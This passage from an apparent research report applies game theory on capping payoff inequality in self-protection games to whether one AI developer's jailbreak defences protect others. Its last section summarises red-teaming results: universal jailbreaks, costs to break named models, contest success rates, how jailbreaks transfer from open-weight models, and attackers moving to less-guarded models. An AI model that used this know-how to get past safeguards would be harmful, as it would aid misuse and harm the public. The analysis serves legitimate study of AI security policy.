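| 50% | 1.02 | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.6% |

The calculated risk of 12.1% in the first row is close to the 12.4% implied by the reported costs, so the simplified equation is a fair approximation. Infections fall by 40% if about 5% of the low-loss group switch from going out to staying in, and by more than 80% if 10% switch.

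Even the people who give up their outings are better off after the move from 60.2% to 55%. With the value of company worked out above, the cost to a low-loss person who switches from high to low contact falls from about 0.2 to about −0.2, where a negative cost means that the company is worth more than the risk. For those who keep going out, the cost is lower still, at about −0.4. The high-loss group's cost falls from about 9 to about 5.

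The difference between −0.2 and −0.4 is also why the improvement does not happen without a cap. Each person who stays in would rather be one of those who go out, and as they start going out again, the epidemic grows until the two choices are equally bad. The high-loss group already keeps its contact at the minimum, so it can do no more. The remaining waste comes from low-loss people free riding on one another, and the cap stops this only because their extra contact happens to widen the gap with the high-loss group.

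The effect depends heavily on the parameters. Contact can only vary between 0.5 and 0.8, and within that range the reproduction number crosses 1, where small changes in behaviour have very large effects. If the disease spread fast enough to infect most people even at the minimum level of contact, the low-loss group would have much less to gain.

### What is proved and what is computed

The 2021 preprint characterises the equilibria and proves results about how individuals behave, including their choice of extremes and the order in which the groups cut contact. Its findings about who gains from the cap come from computed examples.

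According to the abstract of the journal version, published in *Applied Mathematics and Computation*, Kordonis and colleagues also found that a single cap often permits a continuum of generalised Nash equilibria, one of which is a Pareto improvement on all the others. They give conditions under which a tighter cap benefits everybody, and a bargaining procedure for choosing the cap. Bargaining makes sense because the groups can prefer different caps. In the example, the high-loss group gains from every tightening, but the low-loss group has to give up social contact to achieve it and may prefer to stop earlier.

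One cap can allow many equilibria. By the same calculation as in the table, the variance is roughly 4.6 if 55% of the low-loss group choose 0.8 and the rest choose 0.5, and about the same if everyone in the group chooses 0.68. Without a cap nobody would stay at 0.68, because one of the extremes would always be at least as good, but under a cap people can stay at an intermediate level if moving to the maximum would break the limit. The preprint's search covered only capped equilibria in which everyone in a group chooses the same contact level, so its simulations do not show how people would fare in the others.

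In other games with a shared limit, the total benefit can depend greatly on which equilibrium the players reach. Kulkarni (2019), in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, studied players who divide a resource of fixed capacity. Across the games he considered, the best generalised Nash equilibria achieved the full possible benefit and the worst achieved none. Dividing a resource is different from avoiding an infection, and an equilibrium that everybody prefers is an obvious one to aim for. But a limit doesn't by itself bring that equilibrium about, so the players would still have to coordinate.

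### If people can change their behaviour during the wave

*Dynamic Games* lets people change their level of contact during an epidemic, as real people do, by choosing again at regular intervals, such as every week. It also allows any number of types. Most of the earlier results still hold. In each interval a person still chooses either the minimum or the maximum, and goes out when enough other people are out relative to the number of infectious people around. A more vulnerable person never has more contact than a less vulnerable one. Identical people may still behave differently, as in the low-loss group above.

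That study has no payoff cap, however, and it matters whether the shortfall a cap would correct persists once people can adjust. It disappears in one special case. Olson and Reluga (2026), in *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics*, modelled identical people facing a disease from which nobody recovers, with a vaccine due on a known date. At equilibrium, people live normally until the risk reaches a certain level, then isolate completely until the vaccine arrives. Among all plans with a single switch of this kind, the equilibrium is also the best for the community, and nobody free rides.

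The explanation is that the person deciding when to isolate already bears all the harm from waiting. Someone infected just before everyone isolates would normally be a danger to others. But the others are about to protect themselves completely, and their losses from doing so don't depend on how many people are infected, so the extra case doesn't make them worse off.

Without complete protection, the shortfall can be very large. *The social cost of contacts* models the first wave of COVID-19 in Germany, with people grouped by age and sex and free to change their contacts over time. Selfish people eventually cut contacts to about a third of normal, which is enough to stop the epidemic growing, but only when infections are about a hundred times as common as under the plan that is best for the whole population. Several times as many people die as under that plan. Letting people adjust their behaviour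 therefore does not generally remove the problem a cap is meant to solve. However, nobody has shown that the low-loss group's gain in the fixed-behaviour example would remain if people could respond to each week's infections. The low-loss group might then avoid some of the risk through timing alone, and a cap would add less.

The all-or-nothing choices are less robust. Olson and Reluga point out that this pattern comes entirely from their model's assumption that each unit of spending on distancing reduces risk by the same amount. If the first precautions were the most effective, people would generally adjust gradually. *Understanding Nash epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for a gradual equilibrium, in which the strength of distancing is proportional to how bad people think an infection would be and to how many people are currently infected. Olson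 and Reluga object that the costs in that model were chosen partly for mathematical convenience. The disagreement affects predictions of what people do without a cap more than the case for having one, because people who distance gradually can still leave most of the benefit of their caution to others.

### More groups and other kinds of protection

With only two groups of fixed size, and equal costs within each, limiting the variance is the same as limiting the gap between them. With three groups, a cap on variance could be met by bringing two large groups closer together while a small, very vulnerable one fell further behind. The German model suggests how quickly the number of groups can grow, since young men keep the most contacts at its selfish equilibrium and old men come second, an order that age alone would not have predicted. Anyone writing a rule for a more varied population would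 need to specify which differences it was meant to reduce.

People in the Kordonis model also have only one way to protect themselves. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Braess's Paradox in Epidemic Game*, simulated people who could choose between a vaccine that always works, a cheaper precaution that works only some of the time, and nothing. Improving the precaution sometimes made the epidemic larger. On a square grid of contacts, this happened as the precaution's success rate rose from about 30% to about 40%, because people who would have been vaccinated switched to it. Average payoffs also fell. A cap that led people to replace a strong measure with a weak one could do similar damage, which the Kordonis model cannot show.

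### Less contact also means less company

Distancing lowers other people's risk of infection, but unlike vaccination, it also reduces their social contact. In the example, cutting the share of the low-loss group at high contact from 60.2% to 55% lowers average contact in the population by only about 2%, while infections fall by 40%.

The balance depends on who is infectious. McAdams and Day (2024) consider a political leader who can order people who have not yet been sick to stay at home or to go out. If only people with symptoms spread the disease, activity by people who are still well benefits others, so the leader never orders them to stay in and may order them to go out. They might all prefer such an order even though each would choose to stay at home. If only people without symptoms spread the disease, the leader never orders people to go out but may order them to stay in. A payoff cap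 that reduced healthy people's contact would be a mistake in the first case. Kordonis and colleagues avoid the distinction by having everyone keep the same contact level whether infected or not.

Distancing games can also have multiple outcomes because, as in *Nash SIR* (2020), social and economic activity is worth more to each person when others are active. If people expect the streets to be empty, they have less reason to go out, so the same disease can produce more than one equilibrium epidemic depending on what people expect. An announcement that changed expectations could then shift behaviour without any limit on payoffs.

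### Who would enforce the cap

Kordonis and colleagues describe the players as setting the limit themselves because they want low inequality, but do not say who would check it or what would happen to someone who ignored it. This is a serious gap because a low-loss person can gain by going out more without noticeably changing the variance, which is also what made a new definition necessary. Wanting a more equal society would therefore not be enough to keep that person at home. If every low-loss person goes out more for this reason, the limit fails, even though none of them has broken it alone. *Nonatomic Aggregative Games* notes the same weakness in procedures where players adjust one at a time, since their separate improvements can add up to a violation of the shared limit.

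Some outside authority therefore has to turn the cap into limits on what people do. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) gives treaties between nations as an example of how a shared limit might be imposed, and shows that such a limit can guarantee an equilibrium in games that might otherwise have none. This guarantee depends on the limit being enforced, and the result does not explain how to enforce it.

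An authority would also have trouble measuring the inequality it was supposed to limit. The costs in the model are expected costs, calculated from each person's risk before anyone knows who will fall ill. Actual losses vary far more, since most high-loss people escape infection and a few lose 80. In the uncapped example, the variance of actual losses would be about 160, compared with 12.8 for expected costs, and most of the difference is due to luck. An authority that capped the spread of actual losses would mainly be trying to even out luck, as insurance does. To apply the cap as Kordonis and colleagues define it, the authority would have to estimate in advance how likely each group was to be harmed, how much it would lose if harmed, and how much it valued the activity it was asked to give up.

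## When a payoff cap helps everyone and when it does not

In the epidemic example, both groups gained from a payoff cap because the disease was close to the point where it could no longer grow. Both groups can also gain in a game without such a tipping point, so a cap could be useful in other settings. The game below is a hypothetical example, not taken from any published study.

### Two groups and no tipping point

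Each of a very large number of players chooses an effort *x* to put into protection. A player's cost is

*G*(1 − *ax* − *bX*) + *x*²/2.

Here *G* is the player's loss if the harm occurs, *X* is the average effort of all players, and the bracket is the chance of being harmed. The number *a* measures how much a player's own effort lowers that chance, and *b*, the spillover, measures how much average effort lowers it. The last term is the burden of effort, which rises faster the more effort the player makes.

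Suppose 80% of players have a loss of 1 and 20% have a loss of 3, and *a* and *b* are both 0.3. No single player noticeably changes *X*, so each raises its effort until the private benefit of a little more effort, *aG*, equals the payoff it gives up to make that effort, *x*. At the Nash equilibrium, low-loss players therefore choose an effort of 0.3 and high-loss players choose 0.9.

The table shows the effect of tightening a cap on the gap between the two groups' costs, with high-loss effort held at 0.9. The last row shows the efforts that would minimise the average cost across all players.

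| | Low-loss effort | High-loss effort | Low-loss cost | High-loss cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.829 | 2.217 | 1.388 |
| Cap of 1.244 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.800 | 2.044 | 1.244 |
| Cap of 1.042 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.829 | 1.871 | 1.042 |
| Cap of 0.807 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.906 | 1.713 | 0.807 |
| Lowest average cost | 0.72 | 1.32 | 0.791 | 1.927 | 1.136 |

The cap works as it does in the epidemic. If a group of low-loss players went back to an effort of 0.3, the payoff gap would widen past the cap, because high-loss players suffer three times as much from the extra risk.

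Both groups gain as the cap tightens from 1.388 to 1.244. Tightening it further shrinks the low-loss group's gain, and below 1.042 that group is worse off than without a cap. The high-loss group keeps gaining as the cap tightens, so the groups would agree to have a cap but disagree about how tight to make it.

### The condition for mutual gain

Let *n* be the low-loss group's share of the population and *G* be the group's loss. If every low-loss player makes one more unit of effort, average effort rises by *n*. Each of them then gains *aG* from their own effort and *bnG* from the group's. The best common effort for the group is therefore *aG* + *bnG*, which is 0.54 in the example.

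The group's cost is a parabola in its common effort, so it rises equally on either side of this lowest point. At an effort of *aG* it equals the cost without a cap, and it reaches that level again at the same distance on the other side. The low-loss group therefore gains as long as its effort is above *aG* and below

*aG* + 2*bnG*,

which is 0.78 in the example. Its largest possible gain is (*bnG*)²/2, or about 0.029. That is 3.5% of its cost without a cap, while the high-loss group's cost falls by 7.8% at the same point.

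The low-loss group's largest possible gain from a cap depends on the squares of its potential loss, its share of the population and the spillover, so it shrinks quickly when any of these is small. If the group stood to lose 0.1 instead of 1, the gain would be a hundred times smaller. If it made up 20% of the population instead of 80%, the gain would be a sixteenth as large. With no spillover, there is no gain. The high-loss group's potential loss doesn't appear in the condition, so however large it is, it doesn't by itself give the low-loss group a reason to welcome a cap.

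The low-loss group's entire gain comes from ending free riding among its members. Each member loses something by making extra effort but gains more from the extra effort of the others. This matters a great deal when there are few players, as there are among leading AI developers. Suppose there are *N* players of equal weight, *k* of them with low losses. Each player now counts its own effect on the average and, without a cap, chooses an effort of *G*(*a* + *b*/*N*). The range in which low-loss players gain is then 2*bG*(*k* − 1)/*N* wide. With five developers, four of them with low losses, it runs from 0.36 to 0.72. With only one low-loss developer, the range has zero width, because that developer is already doing what is best for itself given the others' efforts. A rule that makes it do more can only hurt it, unless the high-loss developers also do more in return.

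The earlier table with two developers shows how such a return might come about. Without a cap, neither developer bought the defence, and costs were $30 million for the low-loss developer and $45 million for the high-loss one. A cap of $5 million on the gap permits only the outcome in which both buy it, at costs of $26 million and $29 million, so both gain. A looser cap of $12 million also permits the outcome in which only the low-loss developer buys it, at costs of $38 million and $27 million. This second outcome is the only equilibrium under the looser cap, because if both had bought the defence, the high-loss developer could drop its own, save $2 million and still satisfy the rule.

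In that game, the strict cap helps both developers, while the mild one costs the low-loss developer $8 million. A regulator who cautiously started with a mild cap would see it fail and might wrongly conclude that a stricter one would be worse. Tightening the cap changes outcomes gradually when there are many small players, but abruptly when there are two players making a yes-or-no decision. In the two-player case, the regulator needs to know the costs fairly precisely to choose the right cap.

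### Several equilibria under one cap

A cap on the payoff gap does not determine how much effort each group makes. In the game with many players, efforts of 0.54 and 0.9 give a gap of 1.244, and so do efforts of 0.53 and 1.0. The second pair is better for both groups because it lowers their costs from 0.800 and 2.044 to 0.794 and 2.038.

Under the cap, an effort of 1.0 by high-loss players is an equilibrium, even though each of them would prefer 0.9. If a few of them cut back, each would save 0.005, but the risk would rise for everyone. The high-loss group suffers most from that rise, so the payoff gap would widen, which the cap forbids. The same reasoning applies to any high-loss effort between 0.9 and 1.02. Above 1.02, players who make a small cut save enough to narrow the gap, so the cap no longer prevents the cut.

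Among the equilibria with a gap of 1.244, the one with a high-loss effort of 1.02 is best for both groups. Likewise, in the journal version of the distancing model, one equilibrium under a cap is a Pareto improvement on the rest. In both models, the players would still have to coordinate on that equilibrium.

Minimising average cost requires an effort of 1.32 from high-loss players, which no cap on the payoff gap can sustain. In the equilibrium with efforts of 0.54 and 0.9, the cap achieves about 65% of the possible saving in average cost. High-loss players also free ride on one another. A cap can do little about this because they are already the worse-off group, so what they save by reducing their effort tends to narrow the gap. A subsidy for effort could correct both groups' behaviour.

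### Caps that waste effort or reduce protection

With zero spillover, the same cap is purely harmful. Without a cap, the low-loss and high-loss groups still choose efforts of 0.3 and 0.9, and their costs are 0.955 and 2.595, a gap of 1.64. Suppose a rule cuts the gap to 1.50. The high-loss group is already protecting itself as well as it can, and the low-loss group can't help it. Low-loss players can therefore satisfy the rule only by making themselves worse off, raising their effort to 0.83. Their cost rises to 1.095, while the high-loss group's cost stays at 2.595. Narrowing a gap by making the better-off worse off, without helping anybody, is called levelling down.

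If the cap were 1.60, low-loss players could also satisfy it by cutting their effort to about 0.02, because too little protection raises their costs just as too much does, and the rule only limits the size of the gap. This would also be an equilibrium, since anyone who went back to sensible precautions would lower their own cost and widen the gap. Kordonis and colleagues suggest a different shared limit, on the number of people infected, for a health system with limited capacity. Players could not satisfy that limit by neglecting precautions.

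With a negative spillover, by contrast, a cap can help both groups by reducing protection. Let *b* be −0.1, so that each player's protection slightly raises the risk to others, as when a burglar alarm sends burglars next door. Without a cap, the efforts are again 0.3 and 0.9, with costs of 0.997 and 2.721 and a gap of 1.724. Capping the gap at 1.708 leads the low-loss group to lower its effort from 0.30 to 0.22. Both groups' costs fall slightly, to 0.994 and 2.702, because the players had been putting too much effort into protection that shifted danger onto one another. The cap fails if its purpose was to increase protection, and a regulator who looked only at the players' costs wouldn't notice. The most important fact to establish about AI developers is therefore whether *b* is positive for them.

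A tight cap can leave the low-loss group worse off, so more protection is not always worth having, even when the spillover is positive. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about rewards. In its model, an institution pays people who cooperate, and larger payments always produce more cooperation. When each unit spent is worth exactly one unit to the recipient, total welfare minus the spending rises with the payment up to a certain size and then falls. A policy that aims for as much cooperation as possible therefore sets payments too high. A regulator who judges a cap by how much protection it produces could make the same mistake.

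The third kind of failure can happen when players are identical, even without an unusual spillover. In the earlier vaccination example, every child has the same expected loss, 0.20, at the equilibrium of 50% coverage, but at the best level, 60%, only the vaccinated children lose anything. Every cap permits the equilibrium because losses there are equal, so no cap gives anyone a reason to leave it. A cap that allows no inequality also rules out the best outcome.

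A lottery can reconcile the two. If parents drew lots and 60% of them had to vaccinate, every child's expected loss before the draw would be 0.12. This works only if the rule counts losses before the draw. Kordonis and colleagues let people of the same type choose at random, but they calculate variance from the losses that result from those choices, so a lottery would not satisfy a strict cap under their definition. An authority would also have to enforce the result of the draw, because no selfish parent would choose to vaccinate at 60% coverage.

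A limit on payoff inequality helps everyone when the people who would gain by protecting less are also the ones who are better off. This is true in the two-group game with a positive spillover, so the limit restrains the people who would otherwise protect less. Among identical parents, no group is better off, so the limit restrains nobody.

### The price of fairness

*The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, studies a central decision-maker who divides resources among several parties. It defines the price of fairness as the share of total benefit lost by choosing a fair division instead of the one with the largest total.

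One standard they examined, max-min fairness, makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Suppose one plan gives Ann a benefit of 1 and Bob 0.5, another gives Ann nothing and Bob 1, and the decision-maker can mix them in any proportion. The first plan has the largest total, 1.5. The max-min fair choice is two thirds of the first plan and one third of the second, which gives each person about 0.67, for a total of 1.33. That total is one ninth, or 11%, smaller than the first plan's.

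This is the worst case for two parties. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that with *n* parties the loss under max-min fairness is never more than 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)², provided that mixtures are possible and each party could get the same maximum benefit if the decision-maker served it alone. For five parties the limit is 44%. A milder standard, proportional fairness, selects the division where no change would produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Its limit is about 9% for two parties and 31% for five. The loss from fairness can therefore become large as the number of parties grows, although in many real problems it would be far smaller than in these worst cases.

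These bounds do not apply directly to a payoff cap, because they assume a decision-maker who can assign any feasible outcome and starts from the most efficient one. From that starting point, fairness can only reduce efficiency or leave it unchanged. Players in a self-protection game start from an inefficient equilibrium, so limiting inequality can make them all better off. The trade-off between fairness and efficiency still matters when choosing how tight the cap should be. In the two-group game, the gap is 1.388 without a cap and 1.136 at the outcome with the lowest average cost. Lowering the cap to 1.136 therefore improves both equality and efficiency, while lowering it further increases equality at the expense of efficiency.

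Beyond that point, further equality raises the average cost steeply. Even if a planner could choose everyone's effort, making the two groups' costs equal would bring both to about 1.30, which is worse than both the average without any cap (1.11) and the lowest possible average (1.02). Low-loss players' costs would rise by 57%. In the vaccination example, losses are equal at the start, so equality and a lower average conflict immediately. Without a lottery, requiring equal losses keeps the average at 0.20 when it could be 0.12.

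### What happened when unequal people played for money

One laboratory experiment comes close to testing how people respond to a payoff cap. Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *The impact of burden sharing rules on the voluntary provision of public goods*, studied groups whose members got different benefits from a public good. Every member first suggested a minimum amount for the group to provide, and the lowest suggestion became binding. A rule fixed in advance then divided the burden. All the rules led to higher payoffs than purely voluntary contributions. Kesternich and colleagues report that the rule that gave everyone the same payoff was a Pareto improvement on all the others, which theory had not predicted.

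This is the strongest experimental support for the idea that equal outcomes can benefit everyone, but two differences limit how far it applies to a payoff cap in a self-protection game. First, the lowest suggestion was binding, so any member could veto a burden that seemed too heavy. Players would have no such veto if an outside authority imposed a cap. Second, the burden falls on different people. In a public good game where everyone starts with the same amount of money, the members who value the good most end up better off, so equal payoffs require them to contribute more, and they also have the most reason to do so. In a game about avoiding losses, the players with the most at stake end up worse off, so a cap puts the extra burden on those with the least reason to accept it.

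People may also choose equality when it lowers their combined payoff. In *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations* (Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval, 2017), group members could talk periodically and reward one another for their contributions. Groups whose members benefited equally reached the highest possible total payoff. Where benefits differed, almost all groups agreed on rules for contributing, but most either put equality ahead of the total or compromised between the two. Players who can negotiate their own cap may therefore choose a tighter one than would maximize their total payoff.

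A larger group of experiments varies the resources people start with instead of what they stand to lose. This matters because unequal resources can lead to equal payoffs. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which players receive money each round and decide how much to put into a common fund. Each contribution is multiplied by that player's productivity, and the fund is then split equally. If everyone contributes everything, they all end the round with the same payoff, even if some started with more.

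A selfish player contributes nothing in a single round. Over many rounds, players may contribute because the others would otherwise stop. Hauser and colleagues calculated when this threat is strong enough. For example, if two players start with equal money and their contributions are multiplied by 1.9 and 1.3, full cooperation can last only if the chance of another round is at least 37%. If the more productive player has about 69% of the money, a 17% chance is enough. This is because the less productive player, who is most tempted to hold back, now has less to keep and more to lose if the other player stops. But if one player has almost all the money, the other can't pressure them and cooperation fails.

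In their online experiment, groups earned the most when the more productive player also had more money. In these groups, most of the richer players contributed the same fraction of their money as their partners did, even though this meant paying three times as much. When the less productive player had more money, players contributed much less.

In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) repeated and extended this work with more than 1,600 participants in a university laboratory. Pairs shared 48 units of money a round, divided either equally or 36 to 12. The earlier finding held in games like those of Hauser and colleagues. When the player with more money was also more productive, pairs earned the most, and both players contributed everything in 43.5% of rounds, compared with 18.3% when the less productive player had more money. Groups of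 four showed the same pattern.

The result changed in games where each player received a fixed 20 units if the group's contributions reached a threshold and nothing from the fund if they fell short. Unequal starting money lowered the success rate in these games, whether or not the more productive player started with more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to disagreement about what is fair. A richer player may think both should contribute the same amount, while a poorer one may think both should contribute the same fraction of their money. Pairs failed mostly in the early rounds, before players had learned what to expect from each other, but unequal groups of four still had low success rates in later rounds.

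Players in threshold games face a problem similar to choosing among several equilibria under one cap, so these games suggest that unequal players may fail to coordinate even when all would gain. A cap could help if it specified how to divide the burden, but limiting the payoff gap alone does not do this, because different combinations of effort can satisfy the same limit. The equal-payoff rule of Kesternich and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning each member a specific contribution.

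Greater inequality in resources can also make cooperation more fragile. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) compares the division of starting money that gives the highest total payoff with the one under which players need to care least about the future to keep cooperating. Both give more to productive players, but the division with the highest total is always more unequal. In simulations where mistakes and other noise made cooperation difficult, groups earned more with the less unequal division.

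None of these games about starting resources capped anyone's payoff, so they are not evidence that a cap works. They do give a reason to avoid a simpler rule that might be confused with a cap, in which a regulator equalises what players spend on protection or the resources they have for it. Such a rule could take money away from the players who use it best. A payoff cap still lets players contribute very different amounts.

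### Whose payoffs count

The results so far cover only the players, and a cap that benefits all of them can harm others. In the game with a negative spillover, the cap reduced average effort from 0.42 to about 0.36 and both groups gained. If the same effort also protected people outside the game, the cap would leave them less protected. Every player would still vote for the cap, so a regulator who relied on their consent would easily get it.

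A cap that seems to fail when only the players are counted can also be worthwhile when outsiders are included. With no spillover, the cap that raised low-loss effort to 0.83 was levelling down among the players, but it doubled average effort, from 0.42 to 0.84. The players' average cost rose by 0.11, so the cap would be worthwhile overall if outsiders gained more than about 0.26 for each unit of average effort. Requiring the effort directly would still be a simpler way to protect outsiders, because the gap between the players' costs has nothing to do with how much outsiders are at risk.

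A payoff cap can fail to encourage protection, most clearly when outsiders get all the benefit. *Exploring and Promoting Prosocial Vaccination* describes an experiment based on influenza vaccination of hospital staff, in which players who vaccinate protect only patients and gain nothing themselves. Selfish staff with the same vaccination costs would all refuse the vaccine. Their payoffs would then be equal, so they would satisfy even the strictest cap while protecting no patients.

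Players can also narrow the gap between them by passing losses to outsiders. In the two-group game with a positive spillover, a new law might limit the compensation high-loss players must pay to victims, reducing the players' loss from 3 to 2. They then have less to protect, so their effort falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The gap shrinks from 1.388 to about 0.76, a larger reduction than under any cap in the table. Yet average effort falls from 0.42 to 0.36, harm becomes more likely for everyone, and victims receive less when it happens. Low-loss players' cost also rises slightly, from 0.829 to 0.847, because they had been relying on the high-loss group's precautions.

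## Whether one developer's jailbreak defences protect the others

A secure computer protects others much as a vaccinated person does, by not passing on a virus. Zhang and Kapoor (2025) use the same equations for both in *Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion*. In their basic model, where players choose their own precautions, the best possible total payoff is at most e^(*R*₀)/*R*₀ times the total at the worst equilibrium, a bound of about 3.7 when *R*₀ is 2.

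Jailbreaks spread between models only when people reuse them, so one developer's defence affects the others only through what attackers do next, what other developers learn, and how the public and regulators react. Other developers gain if they learn about a flaw that their own models also have, or if the defence prevents an incident that would have turned the public or regulators against the whole industry. They lose if the attackers blocked by the defence move to their models.

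### How well the defences hold

One developer's jailbreak defences can affect other developers only if they stop or slow some attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had examined. But some models took its testers much more effort to break than others. The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the older model in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The newer model took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

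That improvement did not extend to every model or topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) says that recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also says that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defences have improved.

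The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In data from a public contest, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Developers therefore can't expect more capable models to be better protected automatically, and each has to decide how much to invest in defences, as players do in a self-protection game.

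Tests in 2026 found even larger differences. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group led by Gleave, ran the same attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These estimates depend on the tools used. Within a week, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

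Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers also found no fully resistant model that summer. They got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%.

The most recent large test is a public contest that Gray Swan, a security company, held in November 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model and 11.4% for the least resistant. About three quarters of the participants never broke any model. Good defences therefore stop many people and slow down the rest, but a blocked attacker has a good reason to try another model because success rates differ so much between models.

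### When one developer's fix helps another

A jailbreak transfers if it was developed for one model and also works on another. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, tested this by trying harmful prompts created for one model on others. Even the method that transferred best succeeded only about 43% of the time on average. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that transfer depends on how strong a jailbreak is against the original model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Developers with similar models can therefore learn more from each other's flaws.

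Jailbreaks also transfer from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which jailbreaks developed on open models worked on closed ones. An open release can therefore harm other developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe directly because their developers monitor use.

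One developer's fix does not necessarily benefit another whose model has the same flaw. If a developer quietly fixes a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model, the rival remains vulnerable and attackers have more reason to target it. The rival gains only if somebody tells it about the flaw and it makes its own fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but the confidentiality agreements in some reward programmes leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another affected company.

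Some fixes are of little use to other developers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biology test in which an early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests with its separate filters turned off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with all their safeguards on had also refused them all, so the problem affected one layer of one model's defences. Other developers could run the same test, but they would probably have to fix any failure by training their own models.

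General methods are easier to reuse. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known type for which defences already exist, and that other developers already use those defences. It has published a minimum standard based on them. But the hundredfold difference in its results arose even though many of the methods were public. One developer's knowledge lowers a rival's risk only if the rival invests in applying it.

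### When an incident could hurt the whole industry

A developer could also protect its rivals by preventing an incident that would lead to a public backlash or restrictions on every company. In the best-known case so far, the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5, but the order did not cover Anthropic's competitors, which could have gained some of its customers. A future incident with many victims might lead to broader restrictions, but there is no good estimate of how likely that is.

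If it is likely enough, protection by one developer can lead others to protect themselves too. Kunreuther and Heal's theory of interdependent security, which they developed for airlines and their baggage, shows why. Suppose that each of five undefended developers has a 20% chance of a disaster, which would cost it $100 million. Three quarters of disasters lead to restrictions that cost every other developer $100 million as well, but no developer can lose the money twice. Each undefended rival therefore has a 15% chance of causing the loss, and a developer's own defence is useful only if no rival does so first. If *k* rivals are undefended, the defence is worth

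$20 million × 0.85^*k*.

With four undefended rivals, the defence is worth $10.4 million to a developer, so nobody buys it if it costs $12 million. But if a subsidy persuades one developer to buy it, each of the others has only three undefended rivals. The defence is then worth $12.3 million to each of them, so they all buy it. Once all five have it, it is worth $20 million to each, so even the first developer would keep it without the subsidy. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping and give conditions for it among players with different costs and risks.

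A payoff cap would not help these five developers, because their payoffs are equal whether all of them protect or none does. A promise or subsidy that gets one of them to start would be enough. The incentive to protect weakens as the number of developers grows. With 20 undefended rivals, the same defence would be worth less than $1 million.

### Where blocked attackers go

Displacement is a negative spillover in which attackers turned away by one target move to another. FAR.AI expects a person refused by one model to try several others, and concludes that safety depends greatly on the weakest leading model that person can access. The prediction is plausible, but FAR.AI's tests measured how hard each model was to break, not what attackers did afterwards.

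There is better evidence that some attackers choose models with less oversight. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It said that attacks had become cheaper largely because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access to a developer's models without permission.

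Cybersecurity Dive reported from a security conference in August 2026 that hacking groups were turning to open-weight models in response to the safeguards on other models. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, suggested that attackers would not want to work where someone might be watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that users can remove safeguards much more easily from open models than from closed ones. They can also turn off separate filters, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

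Yet many attackers still use closed models. CrowdStrike, another security company, examined four hacking groups that had left their AI systems exposed on the internet. The groups carried out attacks between May and August 2026, mostly with versions of Claude but also with open models from DeepSeek (Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models*, 2026). Groups careless enough to expose their own systems may not be typical. Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) analyses records from attackers' computers, which also show them using tools from closed developers, including Claude Code and Gemini. That study looked at cloud-based AI, so it doesn't show what share of attackers had moved elsewhere.

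Some criminals have found open models a poor substitute for closed ones. Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives* reports that attackers are experimenting more with models they run themselves, but with limited success. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken access to commercial ones. Users of such services are still exposed to the closed developers' defences. However, the difference in quality between open and closed models is shrinking. A Lawfare article argues that open models are now extremely useful for many hacking tasks. It cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model that performed competitively with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws.

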